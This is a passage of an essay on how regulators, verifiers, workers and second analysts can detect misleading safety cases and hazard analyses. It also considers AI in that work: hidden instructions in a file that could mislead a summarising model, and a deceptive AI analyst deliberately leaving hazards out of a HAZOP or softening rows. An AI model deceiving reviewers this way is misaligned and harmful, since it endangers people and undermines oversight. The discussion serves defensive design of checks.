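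NOPSEMA's instructions for submissions, updated in June 2026, cover file sizes and the scale of drawings but do not mention AI. These instructions are administrative, so NOPSEMA may have stated a view elsewhere or not yet published one. NOPSEMA's *AI transparency statement* limits the regulator's own use of AI to internal tasks such as transcribing meetings and summarising documents, and rules it out for compliance, auditing and regulatory decisions.

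A regulator that reads everything unaided may fall behind companies that write with AI, but reading with AI also has risks. ONR is trying out language models to help with regulatory work. If an inspector used one to summarise a safety case, a dishonest author could hide instructions to the model in the file, or test drafts on the same model until its summary left out the weak point. It would be safer for inspectors to use such a tool to find contradictions, which they can then confirm by reading the passages themselves, than to decide which passages to skip.

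NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new safety case, so it already has to be selective. Besides its general assessment, it examines at least three topics in detail for new cases and five-yearly revisions. If a case had 15 topics and NOPSEMA chose three at random, a false claim would have a one in five chance of falling within one of them. Over three five-yearly rounds, the chance would rise to about one in two. If companies can predict the topics, the chance may stay close to zero. Assessors should therefore choose some topics for their importance and at least one at random, after the company has submitted the case.

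## Checks made on the plant itself

A regulator who assesses a safety case has to rely on what the duty holder wrote about the petrol tank's trip, but a technician can test the trip by raising the petrol to its sensor and seeing whether the inlet valve closes. The wording of the hazard analysis worksheet cannot change that result. The analysis can, however, influence whether anyone runs the test, how they run it and what counts as a pass.

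### How a barrier gets onto the test list

British law requires offshore duty holders to run a verification scheme for their safety-critical elements. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define these as parts of an installation, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one or limit its effects. Under regulation 9, the duty holder lists the elements, invites an independent verifier to comment on the list, and records any reservations the verifier has. Each element has a performance standard, such as the time a valve may take to close. The verifier examines the elements, tests them where appropriate, and reports to the duty holder, which must act on the report.

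These rules do not cover petrol depots, but the tank can serve as an example of how such a scheme might fail. Suppose the space between the trip's sensor and the roof vents can hold 12 cubic metres of petrol.

| Step | Sound version | Version that follows from a misleading analysis | What the verifier would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of elements | Includes the trip, because an overflow could cause an explosion | Omits the trip, because the HAZOP says an overflow would only form a pool | Nothing, because the scheme does not cover the trip |
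| Performance standard | The valve closes within 45 seconds | The valve closes within 60 seconds | It closes in 55 seconds and passes |
| Test method | Raise the petrol to the sensor | Move the test lever | The valve closes, whether or not rising petrol would have triggered it |
| Date | The verifier chooses it without notice | The duty holder arranges it for the week after the annual service | The trip works that week |

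Omitting the trip from the list of safety-critical elements does the most damage, and the analyst can cause this without mentioning the trip. An element qualifies only if it matters to a major accident, so the trip no longer qualifies if the HAZOP understates what an overflow can do. Leaving out a hazard also keeps any barrier that exists only to control that hazard off the list.

The performance standard is faulty because a cause is missing from the HAZOP. At 550 cubic metres an hour, petrol takes 79 seconds to fill the remaining space, so a 60-second limit for closing the valve looks safe. At 900 cubic metres an hour, it takes only 48 seconds. If the HAZOP left out the rise in pipeline flow, a trip that closes the valve in 55 seconds will pass its test, but about 1,750 litres will overflow at the higher flow rate.

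A verifier can question the list. HSE's *Effective implementation of offshore verification requirements* (2012) recommends that verifiers review how the duty holder identified the elements, review the resulting list, and judge whether the underlying hazards are the relevant ones. However, *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) reports on an HSE pilot project which found that verifiers do not always have an up-to-date "line of sight" from the hazards in the safety case to the equipment. Verifiers who lack this cannot tell whether the list is complete.

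A verification company has raised a similar concern. In *Lloyd's Register Next-Generation Verifiers*, Nawaz, Matellini and colleagues ask why the lists are generally identical when each installation has its own safety case. A list copied from another platform will include the fire pumps but may omit a barrier against a hazard that only this platform has.

Much of the verifier's work is also reading. HSE's *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable' at the commencement* tells inspectors that a verifier may examine design documents, certificates and risk assessments, and needs to read only enough of the evidence to be confident that the duty holder's process would have produced a relatively error-free element. That is reasonable if errors are honest, but, like the sample of 40 worksheet entries, it could easily miss one false document among hundreds.

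The pilot project's own method would be harder to evade, because an analyst would have trouble predicting which events the team would choose. A team of specialists read the safety case and the verification scheme and looked for two or three events with severe consequences, preferably ones that were peculiar to the installation and for which the reasoning seemed weak. Inspectors then traced those events to the equipment and the people responsible for it. A verifier could also draft a list of critical elements from the drawings and from accidents elsewhere before seeing the duty holder's list.

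HSE suggests putting the verifier's visits into the duty holder's maintenance plan so that the verifier gets enough time and help. This helps when the company is honest, but it can also weaken the check, because the duty holder then knows when the test will happen. A verifier should therefore keep some visits out of the plan.

It is unclear how much verification improves safety. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification of elements* tried to compare verification with the older system of certificates, but there was too little cost data, and the researchers could not separate the effects of verification from those of other changes. They relied on interviews instead.

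### What inspectors found on accepted installations

The best evidence about the condition of safety-critical equipment comes from Key Programme 3, in which HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, belonging to 33 duty holders, between 2004 and 2007. Powell (2008), who headed HSE's Offshore Division, explains in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that HSE was worried about deteriorating equipment, which had directly caused two deaths in 2002.

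*Managing fire and explosion hazards on offshore ageing installations* (Holmes, Connolly and colleagues, 2009) reports that inspectors sampled about 40% of installations. They looked at maintenance management and the general state of the plant, and watched tests of some equipment, such as fire pumps, gas detectors, pressure relief valves and the deluge systems that spray water on a fire.

According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three, usually two specialists from different fields and a regulatory inspector, scored each topic by colour. Red meant a major failing, amber an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green compliance. White meant that the team had not tested the item or had no evidence. A committee later gave each platform one overall colour for each topic.

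The physical state of the plant was rated red or amber on 58% of installations, and Offshore Technology puts the share rated red at 16%. Safety and Health Practitioner's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) adds that inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, about 14 years' work for one person. The ten mobile drilling units did better than other installations on most measures, but their deluge systems and the doors and ventilation of the temporary refuge, where the crew shelters from a fire, were still a significant concern. Powell notes that all of these were key issues at the time of Piper Alpha.

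Some tests could not have exposed a fault. Powell reports that companies used performance standards that nobody could measure, or one standard for all their installations although the equipment differed. They also did too little full-loop testing, which checks everything from the sensor to the final valve together. If a technician tests the tank's trip only by sending a signal to the valve, a broken sensor will go unnoticed.

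These installations all needed an accepted safety case to operate legally, and verifiers had been checking their critical equipment. Acceptance therefore did not ensure that the barriers described in the safety case still worked. Powell attributes this to cuts in staff and maintenance when oil was cheap in the 1990s, which some companies had never made up for. A statement such as "the deluge system protects this area" could have been true when HSE accepted the case and false ten years later. An analyst who knows the equipment has decayed can mislead the regulator by leaving the old text in place.

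The industry objected to the conclusion that the installations were unsafe. Chris Allen of the trade association Oil & Gas UK argued that HSE would have had a duty to shut them down if they were. His argument was reasonable, because an installation has several barriers and an amber rating meant a weakness that the company could manage. But a platform can be safe enough to keep running and still be less safe than its safety case implies. Between March 2005 and October 2007, HSE served 18 improvement or prohibition notices over the condition of equipment after Key Programme 3 visits.

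HSE targeted its inspections, so 58% may not be the rate for all British installations. The colour ratings also depended partly on duty holders' answers to set questions, so a well-prepared manager could have got a green rating where amber was deserved. That would have been easier for maintenance planning than for a fire pump that failed to start in front of an inspector.

HSE reviewed progress in 2009 and found that companies had satisfactorily dealt with all the red scores. But Energy Voice reports that some performance standards still could not be measured effectively, and that companies were not making full use of what their verifiers told them. There were still about 60 significant releases of oil or gas a year.

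The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare alarming safety failings in North Sea* describes a more recent case of similar problems, set out in a 2022 letter to TotalEnergies about its Dunbar platform. A deluge system had failed its test, and staff returned it to service without retesting it. For eight months they repeatedly confirmed in the records that debris was stuck in the nozzles, but nobody raised a repair order. A physical test therefore helps only if someone has to act on a bad result.

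### Who pays the verifier

Under the 2015 regulations, verifiers are independent if they do not examine their own work, nothing else compromises their objectivity, and they are sufficiently separate from the management system responsible for the equipment. The definition does not mention payment, and the duty holder chooses and pays the verifier.

The most serious case of a disaster following certification is the collapse of a mining-waste dam near Brumadinho, Brazil, in January 2019, which killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), by the human rights group ECCHR.

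In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Vale with misleading investors. SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016, obtained fraudulent stability certificates and removed auditors who refused to comply. It also alleged that one auditor promised declarations in return for lucrative contracts. Vale denied the allegations and said it would defend itself vigorously (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over 'False and Misleading' Claims About Safety*, 2022).

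TÜV SÜD also denies liability. Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears* reports that TÜV SÜD's lawyers expressed regret in a Munich court but said a dam's operator is responsible for its stability. WTOP's *German court hears damages claim over Brazil dam collapse* (2021) reports that they blamed the collapse on drilling and blasting for which Vale was responsible. The claimants say TÜV SÜD declared the dam stable although it knew of problems.

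The courts have not settled the matter. In 2023 a Brazilian federal court accepted criminal charges against Vale, TÜV SÜD's subsidiary and 16 individuals (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *TÜV SÜD Vale criminal lawsuit re Brumadinho dam collapse filed in Brazil*). The trial opened in February 2026. In Munich, prosecutors are still investigating and the civil case continues. On 1 December, Nascimento (2026) reported in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the court there would hear the engineers who certified the dam.

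A client who can replace its verifier can weaken the check even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a dam is unsafe and each competent firm independently has an 80% chance of refusing to certify it. A regulator who appoints one firm will get a false certificate 20% of the time. An owner who can try up to five firms in turn will get a false certificate 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and readers of the certificate will not see any earlier refusals.

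Money also has more influence where the result depends on judgement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports an accusation that TÜV SÜD's employees noted that the dam did not reach the required stability factors, then used new and faulty calculation methods instead of refusing to issue a declaration. If that is true, they skewed the result in a way that LOPA also permits. A verifier who watches the tank's inlet valve stay open has much less room to reinterpret the result.

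The British offshore system has a similar commercial structure. Potter and Holroyd explain that before Piper Alpha, the government appointed six organisations to certify installations, and operators chose and paid one of them. After the reforms, the duty holder became responsible for making sure its verifier was competent. Four firms now do most of this work, so an operator has few alternatives if one refuses, but a firm that loses a large client may struggle to replace it. The duties also fall on the duty holder, and HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* states that the verifier had none under those regulations, which preceded the current ones.

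A regulator could choose the verifier, or at least receive the reports directly. It would take fewer resources to require the duty holder to announce any change of verifier and to let the outgoing firm explain why it left. A verifier could still soften its findings to keep a contract, but the duty holder would find it much harder to hide that it was shopping for a favourable verifier.

### What the workforce knows

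The technician who disconnected the tank's trip knows that it does not work, even if the safety case describes it as working. The law gives offshore workers a way to contribute this kind of knowledge by requiring companies to consult elected safety representatives when preparing or revising a safety case. Schedule 6 of the 2015 regulations requires the case to summarise how the company did this. A company that intends to mislead can still choose which parts of the case to show the representatives and how long to give them to review it.

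A 1995 survey that HSE commissioned from a company at Aberdeen University suggests consultation was fairly weak. Researchers collected 1,102 questionnaires, mostly at heliports where workers were waiting to fly offshore. About a third of the safety representatives felt inadequately informed about the safety case, and slightly more felt that the people they represented were too. Managers and supervisors were their main source of information. Few representatives regularly used any of their rights other than the right to read the case.

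Only 90 current or former representatives answered the extra questions meant for them, and 38 of those had left the role before 1993, when there was little safety case work to be consulted on. If "a third" refers to the remaining 52, it means about 17 people, and the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 46%.

Of all respondents, 72% said that the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. But more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote the safety cases. Workers who believe this may see no reason to tell HSE that a safety case is wrong.

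Consultation was still a problem in 2009. Safety and Health Practitioner quotes an industry representative who acknowledged HSE's finding that companies had not effectively consulted safety representatives on safety cases. Energy Voice mentions continuing concern about "not required back", a practice in which an operator tells a contractor not to send a particular worker again. A contractor's employee who has seen this happen to a colleague has good reason not to mention the trip.

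Confidential reporting to the regulator lets workers bypass a manager who might retaliate. The 2015 regulations also require companies to protect whistleblowers as part of building a safety culture. Such reports can add facts that the company's records lack. In 2024 HSE served two improvement notices on Repsol over its Fulmar platform, one of them because the platform had imported gas while three sections of its deluge network failed their performance standard. Energy Voice reports that a man who had found faults there believed six sections had failed. Repsol has since made improvements to comply with the notice. An inspector can check a dispute like this by counting the blocked nozzles, so the regulator does not have to rely on either side's account.

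Both consultation and confidential reporting depend on having enough people on the site. If everyone who knows about the disconnected trip has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 65% when ten people know and 19% when two know. But colleagues influence each other, so ten people who all fear for their jobs may be no more likely to produce a report than two. Confidentiality also fails on a small site, because a manager can easily guess which of two technicians wrote the report.

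Staff cuts also reduce the number of checks. In the 1995 survey, many of the changes that workers thought had harmed safety were staff cuts and the extra work that followed. On Dunbar, the company postponed the repeat deluge test at least twice because of "equipment and manning constraints". Automation could further reduce the checks that people make. If an AI system schedules the maintenance, reads the sensors and writes the log, there may be nobody who can contradict a false entry from memory. A duty holder that automates these jobs should keep some inspections in which a person looks at the equipment and reports the result to someone outside the site.

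### What a test cannot reach

Even an honest test at the tank cannot confirm the trip's failure probability in the LOPA. A technician would need about 300 successful tests in a row, which would take about 300 years at one test a year, to show with 95% confidence that the trip fails on no more than one demand in a hundred. The depot can pool its results with those of similar trips elsewhere, but a reviewer then has to trust other companies' records and the analyst's claim that the trips are similar.

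Testing safeguards separately can also miss a dependency they share. An alarm and a trip may each pass even though both rely on one power supply. Switching off that supply would reveal the problem at once, but a technician will try this only if someone suspects the supply is shared.

Testing some barriers under the conditions that matter would destroy them. A fire damper, for example, closes a ventilation duct to keep out flames and smoke. The usual oven test does not simulate an explosion or a jet of burning gas, so HSE's laboratory bought a standard damper and exposed it to both. HSE's *Application of a testing regime for offshore fire dampers* reports that it failed, and that such a damper would negate the fire rating of the wall around it. A safety case could truthfully state that such a damper had passed its standard test, and an inspector on the platform could confirm that it closed,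 but neither check would reveal this weakness.

Testing can damage a barrier. Step Change in Safety's *Offshore Deluge Systems* (2025) describes steel pipework that companies had tested with raw seawater for decades. Corrosion built up inside, flakes broke off, and the tests gave inconsistent results. An analyst could reasonably cite this to argue for testing less often, and a reviewer would need to ask whether the company could test with fresh water or inspect the pipework another way instead.

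A test also misses whatever the hazard analysis missed. Potter and Holroyd describe the loss of Interocean 2, a drilling rig that sank during a move at around the time of Piper Alpha. The assessment of whether it could survive damage had used generic criteria for a ship collision. Instead, the rig lost its towline, and cargo shifted on the deck and sheared off vents leading to a very large space inside the hull. An inspector could have confirmed that the rig met every criterion in the assessment without looking at how the crew had secured the cargo.

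## Repeating the analysis and estimating what was missed

A test at the petrol tank can show that the trip does not work, but it cannot show that the HAZOP left out a rise in pipeline flow. The most direct way to find a missing hazard is to have a second analyst study the plant. Paying a reviewer to read the first analyst's worksheet is quicker, but a reviewer who starts from the worksheet is probably much less likely to notice something its author left out on purpose.

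### How a draft narrows a reviewer's search

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models what happens when engineers use an AI system for hazard analysis. The title refers to the way an AI draft narrows a reviewer's thinking to the kinds of hazard the AI can identify. Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a number for how much of the reviewer's normal ability remains under it.

| Mechanism | What might happen with the tank | Share that remains |
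|---|---|---|
| The draft frames the problem | The draft lists equipment faults, so the reviewer thinks of more equipment faults and forgets tired supervisors | 0.8 |
| Checking takes time from searching | The reviewer spends 70% of the effort confirming what the draft contains | 0.3 |
| Reviewers doubt findings that the AI did not make | The reviewer thinks of the rise in flow, assumes the AI had a reason to leave it out, and drops it | 0.7 |
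| Managers shorten the schedule | The AI finished its draft in 40 minutes, so the review gets 24 hours instead of 40 | 0.6 |

The first three numbers multiply to 0.168. In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer reviews the AI's draft instead, the chance of finding a hazard that the draft missed is 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.09. The general formula is:

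*share found = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × t × h)ᵏ]*

Here *a* is the AI's share, *h* is the share an engineer finds alone, *s* is the 0.168, *t* is the fraction of the time that remains, and *k* is the number of reviewers. With one reviewer, the result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or 0.68, compared with the 0.85 the engineer would have found alone.

Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. One may be too pessimistic, because in the model a reviewer with 30% of the effort left for searching finds 30% as much, but the first hours of a search probably turn up more than the last. Siddique also mistakenly writes that the AI would have to find 74% of the hazards for this arrangement to match the engineer alone, when the formula gives 84%.

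Siddique compares four ways of combining people and AI. Siddique's model covers incompetent AI systems but not deceptive ones, so the last column of this table goes beyond the model.

| Arrangement | Share found in the example | How a deceptive AI could still hide a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and one person reviews | 0.68 | By leaving it out of the draft |
| Three people and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results | 0.88 | Only by influencing how the lead analyst combines them |
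| People do the analysis and the AI formats and cross-references it | 0.84 | By dropping or softening a row while formatting |
| One person does the analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 0.90 | By keeping quiet about a hazard that the person also missed |

The differences among the three better arrangements mean little. The separate analyses benefit from having three people. With only one person, the formula for that arrangement gives 0.84, lower than the same person's 0.85 alone, which cannot be right if the AI can only add hazards to the list. The AI-drafted version rises to 0.73 with three reviewers but still comes last. If the AI may be deceptive, the order of work matters more than one would expect from these figures, because an AI that works second cannot delete what a person has already written.

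### A hazard left out on purpose

Siddique's 0.68 is an average that includes all the hazards the AI reported. The AI contributes nothing to finding a hazard it deliberately leaves out, so finding it depends entirely on the reviewers. Siddique does not calculate a separate figure for such hazards, but doing so requires only the same illustrative numbers.

| Who looks for the omitted hazard | Chance of finding it |
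|---|---|
| One reviewer who starts from the draft | 0.09 |
| Three reviewers who start from the draft and work separately | 0.24 |
| One analyst who never sees the draft | 0.85 |

On these numbers, it would take 22 reviewers to match one analyst who works without the draft. The 0.85 assumed for the lone analyst is generous, since a deceiver would pick a hazard that people seldom think of. If the figure is 0.33, as Suokas and Pyy estimated for factors in management and information, the lone analyst's chance is one in three and the reviewer's is about one in 30. The lone analyst is still ten times as likely to find the hazard, because the multipliers for the draft and the shorter schedule have not changed.

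An experiment with software developers gives some indication whether the multipliers are realistic. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 professional developers carry out 72 reviews. Some developers started without a review, and others started with one by ChatGPT, which had found 42% of the planted faults on average. Both groups found a median of 50% of the faults. Developers given the AI's review kept 89% of its points and mostly stayed on the lines it had commented on. They were no faster or more confident than the developers who started without it.

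The experiment supports the idea that a draft narrows the search, but the developers did not do worse than they would have done alone, which Siddique's example predicts they would. The results also allow a rough estimate of the multiplier. The AI's review missed 58% of the faults, and the developers added about 8 percentage points, so they found about 14% of what it had missed. Unaided developers found 50% of all faults. The draft therefore left the developers with about 0.28 of their normal ability, compared with Siddique's 0.168 before any cut in time. This estimate mixes an average with a median, and the faults that the AI missed may have been harder to find. Even so, a reviewer with a multiplier of 0.28 would find a deliberately omitted hazard only about one time in four.

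Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. The same precaution makes sense for the first analyst's explanations. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that a reviewer given an agent's own account of its code tends to accept it. Their analysis draws on public documents rather than experiments, but the precaution is easy to follow. The second analyst should get the drawings and maintenance records first, and see the draft and its summary only later.

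### Redoing part of the study

A complete second study is expensive, so a duty holder may ask a second team to redo only some nodes. If a HAZOP has 100 nodes and the team redoes ten at random, a single altered node has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the analyst altered five nodes, the sample has a 42% chance of containing at least one. The team must also notice what is missing. If it finds an omitted hazard 85% of the time when it redoes an altered node, its chance of catching at least one omission falls to 8.5% with one altered node and 36% with five.

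Those are poor odds for catching one omission in one study, but they improve if the same analyst works for many clients. If 50 depots use the same AI model, the model leaves a hazard out of one node in each study, and every depot redoes ten nodes, the chance that at least one depot finds an omission is about 99%. That depot will probably take it for an honest mistake, and most of the others will find no omission. Someone, such as a regulator, therefore has to collect the results from all 50 and look for a pattern.

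The arithmetic holds only if the analyst cannot predict the sample. If the second team always redoes the ten nodes with the highest severity rankings, the analyst can put the omission in the eleventh, which the second team will not check. The first team should hand over a dated final copy before anyone draws the sample, because an analyst who knew which ten nodes were in it could correct them before the handover. Somebody outside the site should draw the sample, using dice or another random source that neither the analyst nor the duty holder controls.

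A random sample can give some nodes a higher chance of selection than others. Suppose ten of the 100 nodes contain enough petrol to kill many people. If the second team redoes seven of those and three of the other 90, an altered node has a 70% chance of being in the sample if it is in the dangerous group and about a 3% chance if it is elsewhere. Favouring the dangerous group makes sense because an omission there could do far more harm. It is still worth sampling the other nodes, since an analyst could safely hide an omission in a node that nobody will ever redo.

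The team should decide which nodes are dangerous from the quantity, pressure and properties of their contents. If it uses the worksheet's severity rankings, an analyst who describes a vapour cloud as a pool fire will also move that node into the group with the 3% chance. Redoing some neighbouring nodes together would also help, in case the first analyst drew a node boundary between a cause and its effect.

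### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams study the same plant separately, the overlap between their lists gives some information about the hazards that neither found. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts.

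Say the first team finds 40 hazards, the second finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found 30 of the first team's 40, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the hazards at the depot, its 36 are three quarters of the total, which must be 48:

*estimated total = 40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48*

The two teams found 46 different hazards between them, and an estimated two remain. A standard correction for small numbers changes the estimated total only slightly, to 47.9. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the number of unfound hazards could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about five because of chance.

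The main assumption is that the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one the first team found. This is often false, because some hazards are much easier to find than others. For example, a depot might have 40 easy hazards, each of which a team finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, each of which it finds 10% of the time. Each team would find about 38 hazards, with about 33 in common. The formula would give a total of about 44, which implies that both teams missed only about one hazard, when they would have missed about 17.

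*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for some hazards being harder to find than others and for inspectors differing in ability. But according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), suitable estimates require at least four inspectors. Few depots will pay for four separate HAZOPs, but a depot might pay for four people to each spend a day listing the hazards of one dangerous node.

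Someone also has to decide which entries describe the same hazard. If differences in wording hide five of the 30 matches, the estimated total rises from 48 to 58, and the estimated number still unfound rises from two to about seven. AI analysts can produce lists of very different lengths. When Tetteh and colleagues gave the same three systems to models from five suppliers, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Part of that gap may come from one model splitting a hazard that another lists as a single entry, so a person needs to match the entries by meaning before calculating the estimate.

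The estimate cannot account for hazards that the operator has hidden from both teams. Suppose there is a bypass pipe around the tank's inlet valve. If somebody leaves the bypass open, petrol will keep flowing after the trip has closed the valve. The operator deletes the bypass from the drawings and gives the same set to both teams. Neither team can now find the hazard from the drawings, so it adds nothing to either list or to the overlap. The formula still gives a total of 48 hazards, two of them unfound, however many such pipes the operator deleted.

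The overlap is also easy to inflate. If the second team does no work and copies 36 of the first team's 40 hazards, all 36 match, the estimated total is 40, and the estimated number missed is zero, the lowest possible. A high estimate of missed hazards is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one can be trusted only as far as the teams and their sources are separate. To protect against false drawings, the second team could start by walking along the pipes, or get its drawings from the contractor that built the depot.

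### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A duty holder can measure how well a review works by planting errors in the worksheet beforehand. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and nine genuine ones. If the genuine errors are equally hard to find, there were about 15 of them and about six remain. This method doesn't need a second team, but the estimate depends heavily on how realistic the planted errors are.

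Medical journals have tested peer review with planted errors, and reviewers did poorly. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average. In a 1998 study that *The Peer Review Process* describes, no reviewer found more than five of eight. A reviewer who catches one error in three would miss a single false entry two times in three. A safety engineer with a week for the review might do much better than a busy doctor, but the duty holder cannot know this without testing it.

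Many planted errors are false statements, such as a wrong number. For hazard analysis, the test should also include omissions, made by deleting rows. It is unclear how much harder omissions are for people to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, concludes that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, a quarter to a third of the time.

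Planted errors will probably also be easier to find than a real deceiver's omissions if the person who plants them has no stake in the outcome. The duty holder could make the test harder by paying an engineer from another depot a bonus for each planted omission that the reviewer misses. That engineer would have much the same incentive as an adversarial analyst and would look for the same weak spots. One or two of the errors could be planted in the drawings, to test whether the reviewer checks the drawings against the plant.

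A planted claim that the trip works would be dangerous if it stayed in the safety case, so the reviewer should work on a separate copy, and somebody outside the review should keep a sealed list of what to remove. The duty holder should probably tell reviewers that the copy contains planted errors, but not how many. This may make them read more carefully than usual, so the duty holder should then tell them the same thing before every review.

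### A second AI model as second analyst

An AI model used in place of a second team can do a second study in about an hour, but the study adds less if the model misses the same hazards as the first analyst. Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate programmers write versions of the same program. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that such versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their faults were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which recounts the experiment, adds that multiple versions may still be useful without independence.

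Repeating the analysis with the same model is the weakest option. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a test in which six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself.

A different model helps, but by less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to missed hazards, it is:

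*both miss = p₁ × p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares that each model misses, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. *r* is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate models make exactly the same errors. The table applies the formula to two equally accurate models, using correlations from recent experiments on other tasks.

| Each model misses | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
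|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 20% | 0.26 (different model families, Gorbett and colleagues) | 8% |
| 20% | 0.36 (same family, Gorbett and colleagues) | 10% |
| 20% | 0.56 (three leading models) | 13% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4% |

Changing to a different model family reduces the joint misses from about 10% to 8%, while halving each model's own miss rate reduces them to 4%. Gorbett and colleagues saw a similar pattern when 15 models judged true and false claims. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairs from different families wrongly accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

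The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By one standard measure, the three together gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which examined over 350 models, had similarly found that their errors overlap. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, so it may not shrink as models improve.

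Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the independent information, from 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone. This matters less for a hazard study, because the analysts pool their lists instead of voting. A weak model's list may include some silly hazards, but it may also include a real one that all the stronger models missed.

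People may make better second analysts than GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because their errors may be less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is loose, and engineers who trained together may make more similar errors than forecasters do.

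*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the nearest experiment to a second hazard review. It used 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, so even the mixed pair missed more than four errors in ten. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer and not because it was a different model. A small model from a third company did no better than Claude Opus 4.6.

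The wording of the request also matters. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note that either contained an added or altered statement or lacked an important fact. Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when a statement had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where 50% is chance. Asking the judge to check for completeness did not solve the problem. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. The better of two such methods flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the correct ones.

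For the depot, this means that a second model should list the possible causes of an overflow from the drawings and the maintenance log, and then check whether the worksheet contains each one. This is a better check than asking, "Is anything missing from this worksheet?" Fox and colleagues' judges had an advantage because the missing fact was always in the transcript, whereas a missing hazard may not be in any document.

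Asking a model about opposite claims can reveal errors even when no one knows the right answer. In one session, the reviewer asks whether the trip has its own power supply, and in another, whether it shares one with the alarm. A model that answers yes to both is wrong about at least one. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. A careful deceiver would give consistent answers, so the method mainly catches careless answers.

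None of these experiments involved a model that left something out on purpose. If the duty holder tells both models not to delay the restart, they may share a reason to hide a hazard, even if they come from different suppliers. Someone with no stake in the restart date should therefore instruct the second model.

### What a second study is worth

A rough calculation shows when a second study pays for itself. The figures are invented, except for the offshore industry's usual threshold of £6 million per life. A team of five that completes four nodes a day needs 25 days to study 100 nodes. At £800 per person per day, a full second study costs £100,000, and redoing ten nodes costs £10,000.

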